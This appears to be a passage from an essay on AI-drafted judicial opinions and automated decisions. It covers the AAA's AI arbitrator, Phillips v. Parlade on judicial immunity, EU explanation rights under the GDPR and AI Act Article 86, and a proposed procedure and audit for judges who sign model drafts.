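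It is hard to say when a model stops helping a judge and starts deciding the case. Opperman wrote of cases in which "the true decision maker was a machine". The law firm Webber Wentzel argues in *The right to a human judge* that this could happen even if the judge writes every word, because she might rely so heavily on a model's analysis that she never considers the case herself. South African law already has a remedy when judges fail to consider a case. In 2025, the Constitutional Court set aside an appeal judgment in a dispute between the inventor Nkosana Makate and the phone company Vodacom because the appeal judges had not properly considered the case, and sent it to a new panel. But Webber Wentzel doubts that litigants can often prove such a failure, since the errors in *FJL v TGO* emerged only because one side's lawyers checked the citations.

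The American Arbitration Association goes further and lets AI draft the whole decision. It introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The system summarises each side's case and lets the parties correct the summary, then drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

Letting the parties correct the summary is a good idea that courts could copy. In *Tickner*, the people whose representations the minister had not read could not check that the summary was fair. But the losing party in an arbitration has few ways to challenge the reasons. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award on grounds such as fraud, bias, serious procedural misconduct or deciding matters outside the arbitrator's powers, but not for an ordinary mistake about the law.

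This is acceptable, if at all, because the parties agreed to it. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls a South African case about an award he had drafted in 1999 as an arbitrator's assistant. The losing company discovered this from the arbitrator's bill and claimed that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, because the parties had accepted that the assistant would do substantive work, and the arbitrator had told him what to write and then revised the draft. People who choose AI-assisted arbitration have accepted similar help, but a tenant whose landlord takes them to court has not.

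The arrangements compare as follows, with Nevada's plan added:

| Arrangement | Who signs | Who can be asked why | What the loser can appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI barred from drafting (Quebec) | The judge | The judge, mainly through the written reasons | The result and the legal reasoning behind it |
| AI help under a judge's control (South Africa) | The judge | The judge, though there is no final policy on what AI may do | The same, and a failure to consider the case properly |
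| AI-drafted award (American Arbitration Association) | The arbitrator | The arbitrator, usually in private | Fraud, bias, misconduct or excess of powers, but not an ordinary legal mistake |
| AI-drafted benefits ruling (Nevada) | The referee | The referee | The ruling, but the court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own |

All four end with a human signature, so a litigant learns almost nothing from the first column. The last column matters much more, because AI drafting is riskiest where nobody can later reopen the reasons. Yet the cheap, high-volume procedures where it is attractive often have the weakest appeals.

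### Suing a judge for leaving the decision to AI

A litigant who thinks a judge let a machine decide might sue the judge. In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada ruled this out in *Phillips v. Parlade*. T. Matthew Phillips claimed that a state judge, Mari Parlade, had relied "wholly" on AI to decide motions in his family court case. US judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, but Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought was not a judicial act.

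Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, sets out the court's four factors for judicial immunity: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. The court dismissed the claim because issuing a ruling is plainly a normal judicial function, regardless of how the judge reached it.

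Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. The court did not need to decide whether she had, because she would have been immune either way. Yona writes in *No Can Sue* that Phillips may now have to show why the court should not treat him as a vexatious litigant, so making this accusation on a hunch can be risky.

The ruling fits the ordinary purpose of immunity, because a great many losing parties would sue if they could do so by alleging that the judge hadn't really thought about the case. But it does not make it lawful for a judge to hand a case to a chatbot. In Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026), Volokh points out that litigants can still raise the objection in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint. The ruling also comes from a single trial-level federal court, and other courts need not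 follow it.

### Are clerks any different?

Lessig (2026), in *Against AI-Shaming v2*, discusses AI-written judicial opinions as part of a wider defence of people who use AI to write. He published it on 4 December with the subtitle "Welcome Judges!". Willison (2026), in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, reproduces the central argument. Lessig argues that important people have always had staff to write for them, and everybody knows this and nobody minds, so it is inconsistent to shame ordinary people for getting the same help from a machine.

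The argument applies readily to judges, whose clerks often write first drafts. If we accept an opinion drafted by a recent graduate, it seems arbitrary to reject one because a model produced the first draft. Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* gives another reason not to worry much about authorship. A scholar's name on an article shows readers who did the work, whereas a judicial opinion is an exercise of government power that one judge signs only by convention.

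Judges already sign opinions drafted by clerks, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that judges must write their own opinions, but it does less to show who answers for the reasons. A judge can ask a clerk why the draft relies on a particular case, and the clerk can remember reading it, admit to having skimmed it, or warn the judge that the other side has a point. A clerk who invents a case will probably lose the job. A model can also answer questions about its draft, but its answer may be a rationalisation made up afterwards, and it has no career to lose if it invents a case.

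Human staff are no guarantee either, of course. Wingate's draft passed through a clerk's hands, and the clerk was the one using Perplexity.

The comparison with staff also overlooks the people bound by a judge's decision. Readers can ignore a politician's ghostwritten speech, but the loser of a lawsuit has to comply with the judgment. That is a reason to ask more of judges than of other people who use ghostwriters, whether a law clerk or a language model drafts the opinion.

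### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

Most automated decisions never reach a judge. Banks, phone companies and public offices make them, and nobody signs an opinion. EU law gives the people affected some rights to an explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her uncreditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result.

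Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would satisfy this requirement, because she could not understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

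This is stricter in one respect than the judicial duty to give reasons, because the explanation has to describe what was *actually* applied. A plausible argument that played no part in the decision would not comply. The court's suggestion about different data is also close to the basic test for a faithful explanation.

In other respects, a company's explanation of an automated decision falls well short of a judge's opinion. If the company tells a customer that she would have passed had she lived at her address for two years instead of one, she knows what to change but hasn't been told why the extra year should matter. The company doesn't have to publish the explanation or treat it as a precedent, so another customer can't rely on it. The GDPR lets her contest the decision and ask for a human to review it, but the reviewer can work for the same company.

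The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. The court has read this fairly broadly, holding in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But a company can still argue that the right doesn't apply because its staff make real decisions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of those mixed decisions. A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring,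 access to public benefits, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts.

A litigant could therefore use Article 86 to ask a court what its AI system did, which an ordinary opinion often doesn't reveal. But the Article doesn't require the court to show that its decision was right, and the "main elements" it must explain could be much less than a full set of reasons. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can also fall outside the high-risk category, so a court might argue that its software isn't high-risk because it only tidied up a draft.

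Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not name Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but the Article depends on a definition of "high-risk" in the chapter the Commission wanted to postpone. Anyone planning to rely on the right will need to check the amended Act for the date that now applies to their case.

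### A judge who signs a model's reasons

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit. A model reads the file and drafts an opinion in the tenant's favor, mainly on the ground that the landlord made no inventory. If the judge agrees and signs it, are the reasons hers?

Reasons can be a judge's own even if she didn't write them. Judges have always taken arguments from lawyers. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered a trial judge who had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft his findings. The Court criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that the findings still belong to the court. It also noted that this judge had announced his decision and essential findings first, let the other side respond to the draft, and changed it before signing.

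That case suggests a procedure for AI drafts:

1. The judge reads the main evidence and both sides' arguments before she sees the draft. A model's summary can help her find things, but cannot replace the documents that might decide the case.
2. She writes a few lines recording who should win and why.
3. She compares the draft with her note. If the draft contains a better argument she may adopt it, but she first goes back to the evidence and records why she changed her mind.
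4. She opens every case and exhibit that the draft cites, and checks that it supports the point.
5. For each reason, she asks whether she would decide differently if it turned out to be wrong, and whether she would follow it in the next case. She deletes reasons that fail, or makes clear that the result doesn't depend on them.
6. She tells the parties how she used the model, and the court keeps her note and the drafts.

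The second step matters most because it is the hardest to fake later. Without a note, a judge who reads a fluent draft may sincerely believe that she would have reached the same view. Liu found that reasons written by someone else reinforced Chinese judges' bias, which also supports making the note before reading the draft. The procedure will use up some of the time the model saved. If a court can't spare that time, it probably can't claim that the judge is making the decision.

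A failure to follow the procedure could be hard to detect. The judges in Johannesburg and Mississippi attracted attention because their orders contained things that did not exist. Invented citations help reveal careless signing, but better models and automatic citation checkers should make them rarer. A judge could then sign an opinion she had barely read, with every citation correct, and an appeal court would see nothing unusual.

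The loser generally can't ask her, either. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that parties should not question a senior official about how he reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge. There are good reasons for this rule, but it means the court itself has to look for the problem.

Time records would help show whether a judge considered a file before signing. If she opened a 300-page file for only four minutes, she can't have considered it properly. Pasquale discusses a broader idea, the "thoughtfulness audits" that law professor Adam Samaha considered with reservations. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them.

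A court could reduce the first difficulty by measuring how many mistakes the judge catches. Imagine that she receives 200 AI drafts in a year. Independent lawyers check a random 50 of them, without telling her what they find, and discover a serious fault in 5, or 10%. We would then expect about 20 faulty drafts among the 200. If she made a substantial correction to only 2, she missed most of them. The sample is small, and the true fault rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, which would mean between 7 and 44 faulty drafts. Even at the bottom of that range, she caught fewer than a third. (The lawyers should of course correct any faults that she missed before the judgments go out.)

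The number of corrections means little without this comparison. A judge who changes 2 of 200 drafts may be doing her job well if only 2 needed changing.

Any lawyer can also read a judge's later published opinions to check whether she adopted the reasons she signed as her own. If a later opinion contradicts an earlier reason, and she neither distinguishes the earlier case nor admits that she has changed her mind, she may never have adopted the earlier reason. The losing party then has a good ground of appeal.
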